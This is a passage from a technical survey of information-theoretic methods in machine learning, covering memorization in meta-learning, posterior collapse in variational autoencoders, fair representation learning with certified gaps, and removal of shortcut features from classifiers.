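where q is the trained distribution of the weights and r is again a standard normal. The penalty is an upper bound on what the weights contain about the training tasks' examples and answers, once the new inputs are known. Storing a fact means setting some weights precisely, and precision costs bits.

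Yin and colleagues penalized only the early layers, which turn each picture into a representation, and not the layers that learn from the examples. In principle those layers could memorize too, if the early ones passed on enough of the picture to identify the object, so whether the method works has to be tested experimentally.

They also prove a bound on the error for new tasks that grows with the weight penalty. For 50 training tasks with 15 test pictures each, the bound adds at least 0.90 to the training error at 95% confidence, and the largest possible error is 1. The bound helps motivate the penalty but guarantees almost nothing in an experiment of this size.

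### The original results

Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-learner. *Model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) adjusts trained weights to the examples with a few steps of gradient descent. A *conditional neural process* (CNP) condenses the examples into a vector and passes it to its predictor along with the new input. The table gives the mean squared error on unfamiliar objects, with rotations scaled from 0 to 10.

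| Method | Pose error |
|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 |
| MAML, penalty on early weights | 2.26 |
| CNP | 8.48 |
| CNP, all weights pulled towards zero (weight decay) | 6.86 |
| CNP, information penalty on all weights | 7.73 |
| CNP, penalty on early weights | 2.89 |

If the rotations are uniformly distributed, answering 5 every time gives an error of 8.33, so the plain CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. Even the best result, an error of 2.26, means that predictions were typically off by about 54 degrees, if the scale covers a full turn.

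The results in the table also depend on where the penalty is applied. Penalizing every weight barely helped, and it restricts the layers that should learn from the examples as well as those that memorize.

In a simpler test, the model had to predict points on a sine wave. An extra input revealed the wave's amplitude during training but was random during testing. The penalty shrank the weights on that input almost to zero, so the model had to infer the amplitude from the examples. In one setting, the penalty reduced the CNP's error from 0.91 to 0.11.

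For classification, Yin and colleagues used handwritten characters from many alphabets and gave each character the same label in every task. With 20 classes and one example of each, MAML labelled 7.8% of unfamiliar characters correctly, close to the 5% expected from guessing. The weight penalty raised this to 83.3%. Before adapting to any examples, plain MAML labelled 99.2% of the training characters correctly and the penalized model labelled 5.0%, which is good evidence that the penalized model got its answers from the examples.

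The gain on photographs was smaller. With five classes and one example of each, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 43.6%, but choosing the label of the most similar example gives 41.1%.

All these results depend on a suitable β. When β was too small, the models memorized and did badly on new objects, and when it was too large, the early layers couldn't hold enough information to do the task. Training loss can't be used to choose β, because models that memorized had a lower training loss than those that used the examples. Yin and colleagues chose it by testing on separate validation tasks, so anyone copying the method needs some tasks where memorization fails.

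### The few-bit bypass

The activation penalty did as well as the weight penalty on sine waves, but not on poses, where the model used the examples at some learning rates and memorized at others. Yin and colleagues suspect that the memorizing networks computed the rotation before the bottleneck and passed only that through it. Such a message is short, however detailed the picture. Naming the nearest of 36 directions takes log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits, and naming one of 20 classes takes 4.3 bits.

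The intended solution has to pass no less information through the bottleneck than the bypass does. The examples show the reference pose but not how the object is turned in the new picture, so even a model that uses the examples perfectly has to pass at least as many bits through the bottleneck as the answer contains. Any bottleneck narrow enough to stop the bypass would stop the intended solution too.

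A theorem about ordinary bottlenecks points the same way. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, consider labels that the input fully determines. By the data processing inequality, I(A; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Z), so for β between 0 and 1

I(A; Z) − β · I(X; Z) ≤ (1 − β) · I(A; Z) ≤ (1 − β) · H(A)

A representation that is just a copy of the label reaches this maximum for every such β, so raising the penalty per bit doesn't make the copy suboptimal. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that nearly the same holds when the input almost determines the label.

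The weight penalty discourages the bypass because it limits the information the network can store in its weights. To compute the rotation before the bottleneck, the network must store the reference poses of all 50 training objects, which take about 260 bits at 5.2 bits each, plus whatever it needs to recognize the objects. A model that infers the reference pose from the examples doesn't have to store any of this. In the pose experiments, models trained with the weight penalty used the examples at every learning rate tried.

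The bypass is still a hypothesis. It fits the results with the activation penalty, where a lower training loss went with a higher test error. One could test it directly by training a new predictor on the representation and checking whether it can recover anything besides the answer.

### Replications and a simpler remedy

Two later papers repeated the comparison between plain MAML and MAML with the weight penalty. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) used the handwritten characters, and *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) used all three harder tests. For characters and photographs, the table gives accuracy with one example per class.

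| Test | Source | Plain MAML | With weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, 20 classes | Yin and colleagues | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Characters, 20 classes | *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* | 23.4% | 84.2% |
| Characters, 20 classes | *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Photographs, 5 classes | Yin and colleagues | 26.3% | 43.6% |
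| Photographs, 5 classes | *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Pose error (lower is better) | Yin and colleagues | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Pose error (lower is better) | *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* | 2.41 | 2.28 |

On characters and poses, the penalized models scored about the same each time, but the plain models varied widely. The gain from the penalty therefore depends mostly on how badly the plain model memorized. The 2021 paper attributes its plain model's better score to a different way of assigning labels to characters, which reduces memorization. On photographs, even the penalized result did not reproduce well.

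Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, couldn't reproduce the pose error of 2.26 with the published code and the settings that Yin and colleagues recommended by email, although they allow that some other setting may have been wrong. They also found that weight decay had worsened the baseline's performance. Without it, plain MAML's error was 3.74 instead of 5.39, which accounts for about half of the reported gain.

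Their own remedy changes the data by adding one random offset per task to the rotation labels of both the examples and the new pictures. The picture no longer determines the right label, and the model can learn the offset only from the examples. With four equally likely offsets, it needs 2 bits from them. The method raises I(A; D | O) itself, which was close to zero in the original training data. Unlike a swapped robot instruction, a shifted label needs no new demonstration, because it is correct by construction.

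The offsets lowered plain MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34, about the level that Yin and colleagues reported for the weight penalty. Rajendran and colleagues' best model combined offsets with random weights and set β to zero, which removed the information penalty. Too many different offsets made the models underfit, so this remedy also needs tuning.

In classification, shuffling the labels between tasks has the same effect, and standard benchmarks already do it. In tests by Rajendran and colleagues, MAML's accuracy on photographs was 30.2% with fixed labels and 42.7% with labels shuffled within the same groups of classes. Fixed labels don't always cause memorization, though. On characters with only five classes, MAML reached 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% with shuffled ones.

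A change to the model can also block the unwanted route. *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) resets the network's final layer to zero, so the model can't favour any class before it has adapted to the examples. This reduced memorization in classifying characters with fixed labels.

### Decoders that ignore their code

A similar problem appears in *variational autoencoders*, which learn to compress data and reconstruct it. In a version for text, an encoder turns a sentence into a noisy code z, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the code. The loss is

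reconstruction loss + D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for sentence x and p(z) is a fixed distribution, the *prior*. Alemi and colleagues point out that this is an unsupervised version of their bottleneck with β set to 1.

Many text decoders predict each word from the preceding words as well as the code, which is the designated input. If the preceding words are enough to model the text, the decoder can use them as a shortcut and ignore the code, as *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) explains. The encoder then outputs the prior for every sentence, so the code carries no information. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*, and a KL penalty close to zero is the usual sign of it.

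Here the KL penalty restricts the designated input, the code, whereas in meta-learning it restricted the shortcut. Sending a bit through the code adds at least one bit to the penalty. If the decoder already predicts as well as the preceding words allow, that bit can lower the reconstruction loss by at most one bit, so using the code cannot lower the total loss. The penalty may not be the only cause of collapse, though. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites evidence that training can get stuck in a collapsed solution even when it optimizes the exact likelihood of the data.

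One remedy is to weaken the decoder by hiding some of the preceding words during training, so that it needs the code to fill the gaps. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) interprets collapse as the result of too much information flowing through the decoder, and uses adversarial training to decide what to hide. The drawback is that such decoders rely on the preceding words to model text well.

Other remedies leave the decoder unchanged. Raising the weight of the KL penalty gradually from near zero gives the decoder time to start using the code, but *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) reports that this isn't enough by itself. The delta-VAE restricts the encoder to distributions whose KL divergence from the prior is at least a set minimum. The model incurs this minimum penalty whether or not it uses the code, so there is less incentive to ignore the code.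 But the KL penalty is only an upper bound on the information the code carries about the sentence, so a minimum penalty doesn't guarantee that the code carries any. An encoder that outputs the same distribution for every sentence conveys no information, yet it can meet the minimum if that distribution differs enough from the prior.

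## Removing sensitive attributes from representations for fairness

An information bottleneck limits the total information a representation carries about its input. Fairness researchers want to limit only the information about sensitive attributes. For example, they may want a representation that helps predict whether a borrower will repay a loan but contains no information about the borrower's sex, race or age. Leaving these attributes out of the input isn't enough, because other inputs, such as job title or writing style, are often correlated with them.

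Usually one party computes the representation and another trains a predictor on it. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) calls them the data producer and the data consumer. The consumer may not care about fairness or may even want to discriminate. By the data processing inequality, no predictor can extract more information about the attribute than the representation contains, so the producer can protect people without controlling the consumer.

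### Two criteria and two information terms

Let S be the sensitive attribute, A the true label and Y the prediction. *Demographic parity* requires Y to be independent of S, so that a lender approves the same share of each group. The usual measure of unfairness is the gap between the two groups' approval rates:

gap = |P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)|

*Equalized odds* requires Y to be independent of S given the true label A. The lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and among those who would not. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) translates these criteria into requirements on the representation Z. Demographic parity calls for low I(Z; S), and equalized odds for low I(Z; S | A).

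Suppose that 80 of 100 older applicants would repay a loan, but only 20 of 100 younger ones. The table compares a perfect predictor with one that approves 50 people from each group, starting with those who would repay.

| | Perfect predictor | Parity predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 80 older people who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, of 20 older people who would default | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, of 20 younger people who would repay | 20 | 20 |
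| Approved, of 80 younger people who would default | 0 | 30 |
| Gap in approval rates | 60 points | 0 |
| I(Y; S) | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| I(Y; S \| A) | 0 | 0.118 bits |
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% |

In this example, no useful predictor satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. The perfect predictor satisfies only equalized odds, and the parity predictor satisfies only demographic parity. Under equalized odds, the gap in approval rates between the age groups is 0.6 times the gap between people who would repay and people who would default. Demographic parity requires the gap between age groups to be zero, which happens only if the lender approves both kinds of people equally often, and that makes the prediction worthless.

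The same conflict appears in real data. Song and colleagues reported results for an earlier adversarial method on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. When trained for demographic parity, the method had a parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.244. Training it for equalized odds instead lowered the equalized-odds gap to 0.074 but raised the parity gap to 0.125.

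The table also shows that parity limits accuracy. Closing a 60-point gap between two equally large groups means changing the decision for at least 30% of people, so no predictor that satisfies parity can be more than 70% accurate on these applicants. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) calculates similar limits for real data sets.

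### How little information is little enough

The data processing inequality limits a predictor's information about the attribute, but it doesn't convert bits into a gap in approval rates. Gupta and colleagues supply the conversion. They prove that I(Z; S) is at least as large as an increasing function of the gap, whichever predictor the consumer trains. For two equally large groups, their result implies

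gap ≤ √(8 · I(Z; S))

with the information in nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points therefore requires I(Z; S) to be no more than 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits, for an attribute with 1 bit of entropy. Above about 0.125 nats, the formula allows any gap at all.

The proof bounds the gap by the summed absolute difference between the two groups' distributions, but half that sum is enough. This tightens the limit to √(2 · I(Z; S)), so guaranteeing a gap of no more than 10 points requires I(Z; S) to be at most 0.005 nats. The perfect predictor in the table has 0.193 nats of information about age, which gives a maximum gap of 62 points, close to the actual 60. Even with the tighter limit, a producer who wants the 10-point guarantee has to reduce the information to a few thousandths of a nat and be able to confirm it.

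### The variational fair autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) changes the variational autoencoder so that its code need not contain the sensitive attribute S. The decoder receives S directly and reconstructs the input from S and the code. Information about S in the code then increases the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training favors a code that omits it. The same pressure causes posterior collapse, but here it helps remove the sensitive attribute.

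The arrangement weakens when the code must also predict a label that is correlated with S, because information about S then leaks back in with the label. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It averages many features of the code within each group and measures how far apart the averages are. In simplified form, the loss is

reconstruction loss + D(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z)) + α · label loss + β · MMD between the groups' codes

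With suitable features and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if both groups' codes have the same distribution, in which case every predictor's gap is zero. A small but nonzero MMD does not limit the gap in this way.

One of their tests used photographs of 38 people's faces lit from five directions, with lighting as the attribute and identity as the label. Logistic regression predicted the lighting with 96% accuracy from the original pictures and 57% from the codes, while accuracy on identity rose from 78% to 85%. Removing the attribute helped because lighting is unrelated to identity. But 57% is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common directions.

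### Adversarial removal and what it leaves behind

Adversarial training replaces the comparison of codes with a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict S from Z. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used the common version known as *gradient reversal*. A special layer between the encoder and the adversary passes Z forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary learns to predict S better, while the encoder gets the opposite gradient and learns to make the prediction worse. In effect, the encoder and the task classifier minimize

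task loss − λ · adversary's loss

and the adversary minimizes its own loss. The adversary's success is only a lower bound on I(Z; S), so reducing it guarantees nothing about how much information remains.

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much information about a sensitive attribute remained in representations of Twitter messages. The main task was to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the sensitive attribute was the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording.) Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, the *attacker*, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same messages.

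| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without removal | Attacker's accuracy after removal | Task accuracy without and with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case, which would have suggested that the attribute was gone. A data consumer could train the same predictor as an attacker, so the attacker's accuracy shows how unfair the consumer's predictions could be. With two equally large groups, the gap between their rates of positive predictions is twice the accuracy, minus 1. The attacker that recovered race 63.1% of the time has a gap of 26 points.

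The attacker for sentiment and race was even more accurate on messages that weren't used in the adversarial training, at 59.7% instead of 56.0%. Overfitting by the encoder doesn't explain the leakage, because attackers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's training messages, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%.

Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Training against five adversaries at once reduced race leakage in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the model couldn't learn the task. Widening the adversary from 300 to 8,000 hidden units reduced gender leakage but not race leakage. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, the attacker scored 60.6% against the encoder trained with the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% against encoders trained with wider ones.

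Part of the leakage may come from rare words. Messages for which the attackers consistently predicted the writer's race correctly contained rarer words than messages for which their predictions differed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updated the representations of these words too rarely to remove the information about race.

Gupta and colleagues found a simpler way for an adversary to fail to detect information. They trained new predictors to recover sex from two adversarial methods' representations of the Adult data, and the predictors failed. After standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the same kind of predictor recovered sex easily. Scaling adds no information, so the representations already contained the attribute in a form the predictor couldn't learn to use. Adding a similar normalization to the adversary during training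 made little difference. Many data consumers routinely scale their inputs, so they could accidentally make the attribute recoverable.

### Upper bounds on the remaining information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, drop the adversary and minimize an upper bound. Their encoder computes Z from the input X and random noise alone, so

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

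If Z holds 5 bits about the input, and 4.9 of them would still be news to someone who knows S, then the other 0.1 bits are about S. A decoder that rebuilds X from Z and S gives a lower bound on the second term, which leads to

I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; X) + reconstruction loss − H(X | S)

The method adds λ times this bound to the task loss. The bound includes an unknown constant, H(X | S), which is the entropy of the input within each group. The constant doesn't affect training, but a producer would need it to calculate how many bits of information about S remain in the representation.

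Moyer and colleagues compared three representations of the Adult dataset that gave similar accuracy on the main task, 83% to 84%. They then trained new predictors to recover sex from each representation. They found that the predictors were right 88.2% of the time with the variational fair autoencoder, 88.8% with an adversarial method and 77.6% with their own method. Their method leaked much less information about sex than the other two, but its predictor still did better than always guessing the more common sex, which is right 67.5% of the time.

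Song and colleagues let the user set a limit on the information instead of a weight on the penalty:

maximize I(X; Z | S) subject to I(Z; S) < ε

During training, the weight on the constraint increases as long as the model exceeds the limit. A single run with this adaptive weight produced more informative representations than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights.

The mutual information I(Z; S) between the representation Z and the sensitive attribute S is hard to measure, so it needs a substitute. One option is the KL penalty from the variational bottleneck, which is a true upper bound on I(Z; S) because it limits all the information in Z. In experiments on the Adult dataset, however, the representations held roughly 100 times as much information about the input as about sex. Tightening the KL penalty enough to guarantee that little information about sex would have removed about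 99% of the information about the input. The other option is to measure how well an adversary predicts S from Z. This retains far more useful information, but it gives an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal.

Gupta and colleagues use the same split as Moyer and colleagues, but estimate the second term with a form of InfoNCE instead of a decoder:

maximize I(A; Z | S) − β · [I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)]

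The critic has to match an input with its representation among candidates from the same group, so knowing the group doesn't help. Matching avoids rebuilding every detail of the input.

The reward for label information is also conditional on S. In the loan table, age alone provides 0.278 bits about repayment, so a reward for I(A; Z) would encourage the model to store age while the penalty discouraged it. Storing age adds nothing to the conditional reward. On the Adult dataset, conditioning the reward on S let Gupta and colleagues reduce the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. However, when the label is the exclusive-or of the attribute and another feature, the conditional reward favours storing that other feature, which a consumer without S can't use.

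In principle, the term in square brackets is an upper bound on I(Z; S), and their theorem uses that bound to limit every predictor's gap. In most of their experiments, however, they doubled the weight of I(Z; X | S) because this worked better. The resulting expression is no longer an upper bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though doubling may compensate for InfoNCE's tendency to underestimate mutual information.

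Gupta and colleagues' method still performed well. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the achievable range of accuracies and fairness gaps it covered. On the Adult dataset, their method scored 0.307, compared with 0.251 for Song and colleagues' method, 0.182 for Moyer and colleagues' and at most 0.155 for the purely adversarial methods.

### Certified representations

A bound on the true I(Z; S) still doesn't give a producer a usable guarantee, because the producer has only a sample of people. Jovanović and colleagues solve this by limiting the representation to a small number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Each cell contains many people, so counting works here, although it wouldn't work for photographs.

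The best possible adversary is then easy to describe. In each cell, it guesses the group whose members are more likely to land there. If its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) is B, then every predictor trained on the representation satisfies

gap ≤ 2B − 1

Jovanović and colleagues compute confidence limits for the share of each group in every cell and combine them into an upper limit on B that holds with 95% probability. This certificate holds for any data distribution and any predictor the consumer trains. To keep the limit low, they choose tree splits that separate the labels while leaving the groups mixed.

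On a set of health insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a predictor trained on one such representation had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified maximum of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other predictors on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all of their gaps were below the maximum.

Sorting people into a few cells discards information, but the best accuracy was within 1.5 points of an unrestricted predictor's. The loss of accuracy could be larger when consumers used the representation for a task its producer hadn't planned for. On one of five such tasks, with the measured gap held to 20 points, accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 78.3% for a method without certificates. The certificate in that case allowed a gap of up to 55 points.

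Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train a candidate representation on one part of the data.
2. Freeze it and train an adversary to predict the attribute.
3. Measure the adversary's gap on the rest of the data, and calculate an upper confidence limit.
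4. Release the representation if the limit is below the user's threshold. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

In tests on three data sets, the six competing methods either broke the fairness limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. Luo and colleagues also considered using the theoretical bounds from earlier work instead of an adversary, but found them too loose to leave a useful representation.

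Their proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence level therefore accounts for sampling error in the held-out data, but not for the risk that a consumer's stronger predictor finds information the adversary missed. Training the adversary after freezing the representation reduces this risk compared with gradient reversal, where the encoder is trained against one particular adversary. Still, Gupta and colleagues' experience with scaling shows that a fresh predictor can miss information too. The tree's certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it covers the optimal adversary.

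In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) penalize distance covariance, another measure of statistical dependence, between the sensitive attribute and both the representation and the predictions. On tabular, text and image data, they report smaller fairness gaps than competing methods in many settings, with competitive accuracy. Most of the improvement remained after they retrained the predictor. Their theoretical limits apply to suitable classes of predictors, so they offer less protection when someone using the representation can choose any model.

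### Removing an attribute does not select another input

A low I(Z; S) prevents a model from relying on S but doesn't determine which other information it uses. As with counterfactual invariance, the simplest way to satisfy it is to predict the same thing for everyone. Louizos and colleagues encountered this with hospital records in which only 15% of patients were admitted. Every method seemed to predict "not admitted" for every patient.

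The limit doesn't ensure that a model uses the same evidence for both groups. Gupta and colleagues argue that it prevents a decision-maker from choosing qualified people in one group and random people in the other, because nobody can tell from the representation which group a person belongs to. This is true of a decision-maker who sees only the representation, but the encoder that produces it can still select people this way. In the loan example, an encoder could set Z to 1 for exactly those older applicants who would repay, and for a random 80% of the younger ones. Z would then contain no information about age, and a lender who followed it would approve 80% of each group. The decisions would be right for every older applicant and for 32% of the younger ones. The fairness limit permits such an encoder, although a reward for label information discourages it.

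A bottleneck on all the other inputs can force a model to use the designated one, because it limits the total information they supply. Removing a sensitive attribute such as age limits only what a representation reveals about age, so the representation can still carry any amount of unrelated information. For example, a lender who wants decisions to depend on an applicant's income can remove age and still get a model that relies on the applicant's choice of phone.

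Removal also lowers accuracy whenever the attribute and the label are truly related, as the 70% ceiling in the loan table shows. Penalizing I(Z; S | A) instead avoids this loss because it permits the perfect predictor, but it treats the labels as correct. If the labels record a bank's past decisions rather than actual repayments, a model can reproduce every bias in those decisions without penalty.

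## Removing known shortcuts from classifiers and robot policies

Debiasing methods use much of the same machinery as fairness methods, but on attributes that predict the label only in the training data. Removing such an attribute should therefore make a model more accurate in use, not less. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, define the problem with mutual information:

I(S; A) in training ≫ I(S; A) in use ≈ 0

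where S is the shortcut and A the correct label. One of their training sets contains only bright dogs and dark cats. A classifier can label all of these by brightness alone, so one of the tests uses dark dogs and bright cats. Researchers judge a debiasing method on data like this, where they have broken or reversed the correlation, and not by how differently it treats two groups.

### What full removal discards

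Suppose a model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and its training set has 200 coloured pictures:

| | Green ink | Red ink |
|---|---|---|
| Low digit | 95 | 5 |
| High digit | 5 | 95 |

The digit's shape always reveals its class. Colour is the shortcut. It agrees with the usual class in 95% of the pictures and contradicts it in 5%, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but colour will be random when the model is in use.

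Requiring a representation Z to contain no information about colour, I(Z; S) = 0, rules out the right solution. A representation that records only the class has 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits of information about colour, because a low digit is very probably green. Any representation computed from shape alone that contains information about the class also contains some about colour, so removing all the colour information would also remove all the class information.

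An encoder that also reads the colour can do slightly better. It can reveal the class of the 10 oddly coloured digits and of 10 others, 5 from each large group, and give the remaining 180 the same signal. Each signal then covers equal numbers of red and green digits. This is the best available solution, and it keeps only 0.1 of the 1 bit of information about the class.

| Representation | Information about colour | Information about colour, given the class | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random colours |
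|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the colour | 1 bit | 0.286 bits | 95% | 50% |
| Records the class | 0.714 bits | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Best with no information about colour | 0 | 0.186 bits | 55% | 76% |

Based on the table, one remedy is to penalize I(Z; S | A) instead. Another is to show the model each oddly coloured picture 19 times, so that all four cells count as 95 pictures. Class then carries no information about colour, so the model can remove all colour information without losing any information about class. Both remedies depend on the 10 odd pictures. Without them, colour and class would always match in the training data, and no penalty computed from those two variables could distinguish them.

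### Adversaries that see only part of the input

The main designs date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers tested them on models now long out of date. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, treated the wording of the question as the shortcut. They trained a small adversary network to answer from the question's representation alone, without the picture, and used gradient reversal to make that representation less useful to the adversary. This adversary needs no extra labels because it predicts the answer itself, rather than an attribute such as age, as a fairness adversary does.

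A strong adversary removes too much. The question has to tell the model whether to name a colour or count objects, and that alone helps to predict the answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a heavy penalty stripped out even this, so they added a reward for a difference of entropies:

H(answer | question), from the adversary − H(answer | question, picture), from the main model

The difference between the two entropies resembles the conditional information I(Y; V | Q), but it isn't a valid estimate because the entropies come from separate networks. The main model could also raise the difference just by becoming overconfident, so the reward updates only the question's representation.

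They tested two models on VQA-CP, the set of questions whose answer frequencies change between training and test, and on ordinary questions:

| Model | VQA-CP | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 25.0% | 52.4% |
| SAN, adversary | 27.2% | 52.2% |
| SAN, entropy reward | 25.8% | 52.4% |
| SAN, both | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| UpDn | 39.7% | 63.5% |
| UpDn, both | 41.2% | 62.8% |

UpDn, the stronger model, improved only slightly overall. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.3% to 65.5%, but its accuracy on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number fell from 46.1% to 35.5%.

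Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found the same pattern with a larger loss of accuracy. On an older version of VQA-CP, the adversary raised their model's accuracy from 37.9% to 45.7%, but on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, it lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 46.9%. Yes/no questions again accounted for the whole gain, and the regularized model often overlooked cues in the question and answered with whatever stood out in the picture.

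Both groups chose their settings on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set with changed answer frequencies. That makes the yes/no gains hard to interpret, since a setting that only shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" in the right direction would score better without making the model use the picture more.

In textual inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise is the designated input, but the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the answer in them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the contradicting hypothesis says she is not taking money for them. The word "not" suggests a contradiction even without the premise. On SNLI, a standard data set, a model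 that reads only the hypothesis gets about 69% right, twice the 34% it would get by always giving the most common label.

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues trained an adversary to predict the label from the hypothesis's representation. Test accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, but the representation still contained clues to the label. A new classifier trained on the frozen representation did nearly as well as a model trained on hypotheses from the start. A classifier reached 63.3% even when the encoder had random weights, probably because the encoder's pretrained word vectors already contained the clues, and the adversarial training never updated those vectors.

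Their other method paired some hypotheses with random premises and penalized the model for still predicting the original label. With strong settings, new classifiers recovered less from the model's encoder than from the random one. But the model's accuracy fell to 78.3% on the test set, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on a subset that excludes hypotheses whose labels are easy to guess. A model that had switched to using the premise should have kept its accuracy on that subset. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain clues, or that the hypothesis's representation also lost useful information.

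### Penalizing information about a labelled shortcut

Kim and colleagues' second network predicts the shortcut itself, such as the colours in a picture. To minimize I(S; Z), they train the encoder to make its predictions as uncertain as possible, and they add gradient reversal. Aiming for uncertainty has an advantage over aiming for errors, because a yes/no predictor that is always wrong reveals as much about the shortcut as one that is always right.

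When trained on bright dogs and dark cats and tested on dark dogs and bright cats, a plain classifier was 75.0% accurate and the debiased one was 90.3% accurate. Converting the pictures to grey gave 83.7% accuracy, and gradient reversal alone gave 83.6%.

The penalty probably helped by discouraging the classifier from keeping detailed colour information. The second network predicted a coarse colour map of each picture, which takes far more bits than the single bit needed for dog or cat. The penalty can't have removed all information about brightness, because brightness matches species exactly in these training data, and a representation without it couldn't separate the dogs from the cats. The classifier also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so it already had features for recognizing shapes.

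The gains were smaller on faces. Kim and colleagues trained a gender classifier on pictures of women under 30 and men of 40 or over, then tested it on older women and younger men. Removing information about age raised accuracy from 59.9% to 68.0%, still not far above guessing. They suspect that age and gender are related in a way that colour and digits are not, so removing information about age also removes evidence about gender.

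*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) replaces the adversary with MINE. This avoids training two networks against each other, but a low MINE estimate doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone.

### Raising the output's sensitivity to every input

Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, don't try to remove anything. Their regularizer adds random noise to one input at a time and rewards the model when its prediction responds. Let f be the cross-entropy between the prediction for the noisy input and the prediction for the original. The *functional entropy* of f is

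Ent(f) = average of (f ln f) − (average of f) × ln (average of f)

This is zero only if f is constant, as it is when the model ignores the input. Because functional entropy is hard to estimate from samples, they use a known inequality:

Ent(f) ≤ ½ × average of (‖∇f‖² / f)

The right-hand side, the *functional Fisher information*, is large when small changes to the input alter the prediction sharply. For each input, the training loss adds λ divided by this quantity, so the loss becomes very large if the model ignores any input.

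Raising an upper bound on the functional entropy doesn't guarantee that the entropy rises too. But the bound itself measures how the output responds to an intervention, so the method rewards something close to the causal definition of use. Only the task loss rewards responding correctly.

When the colours of the training digits indicated their class, a plain classifier ended training with 41.1% accuracy on grey test digits, and the regularized one with 96.2%. But the plain classifier had reached 98.3% at its best point during training, so the regularizer mainly kept the model from losing a good solution, rather than helping it find a better one.

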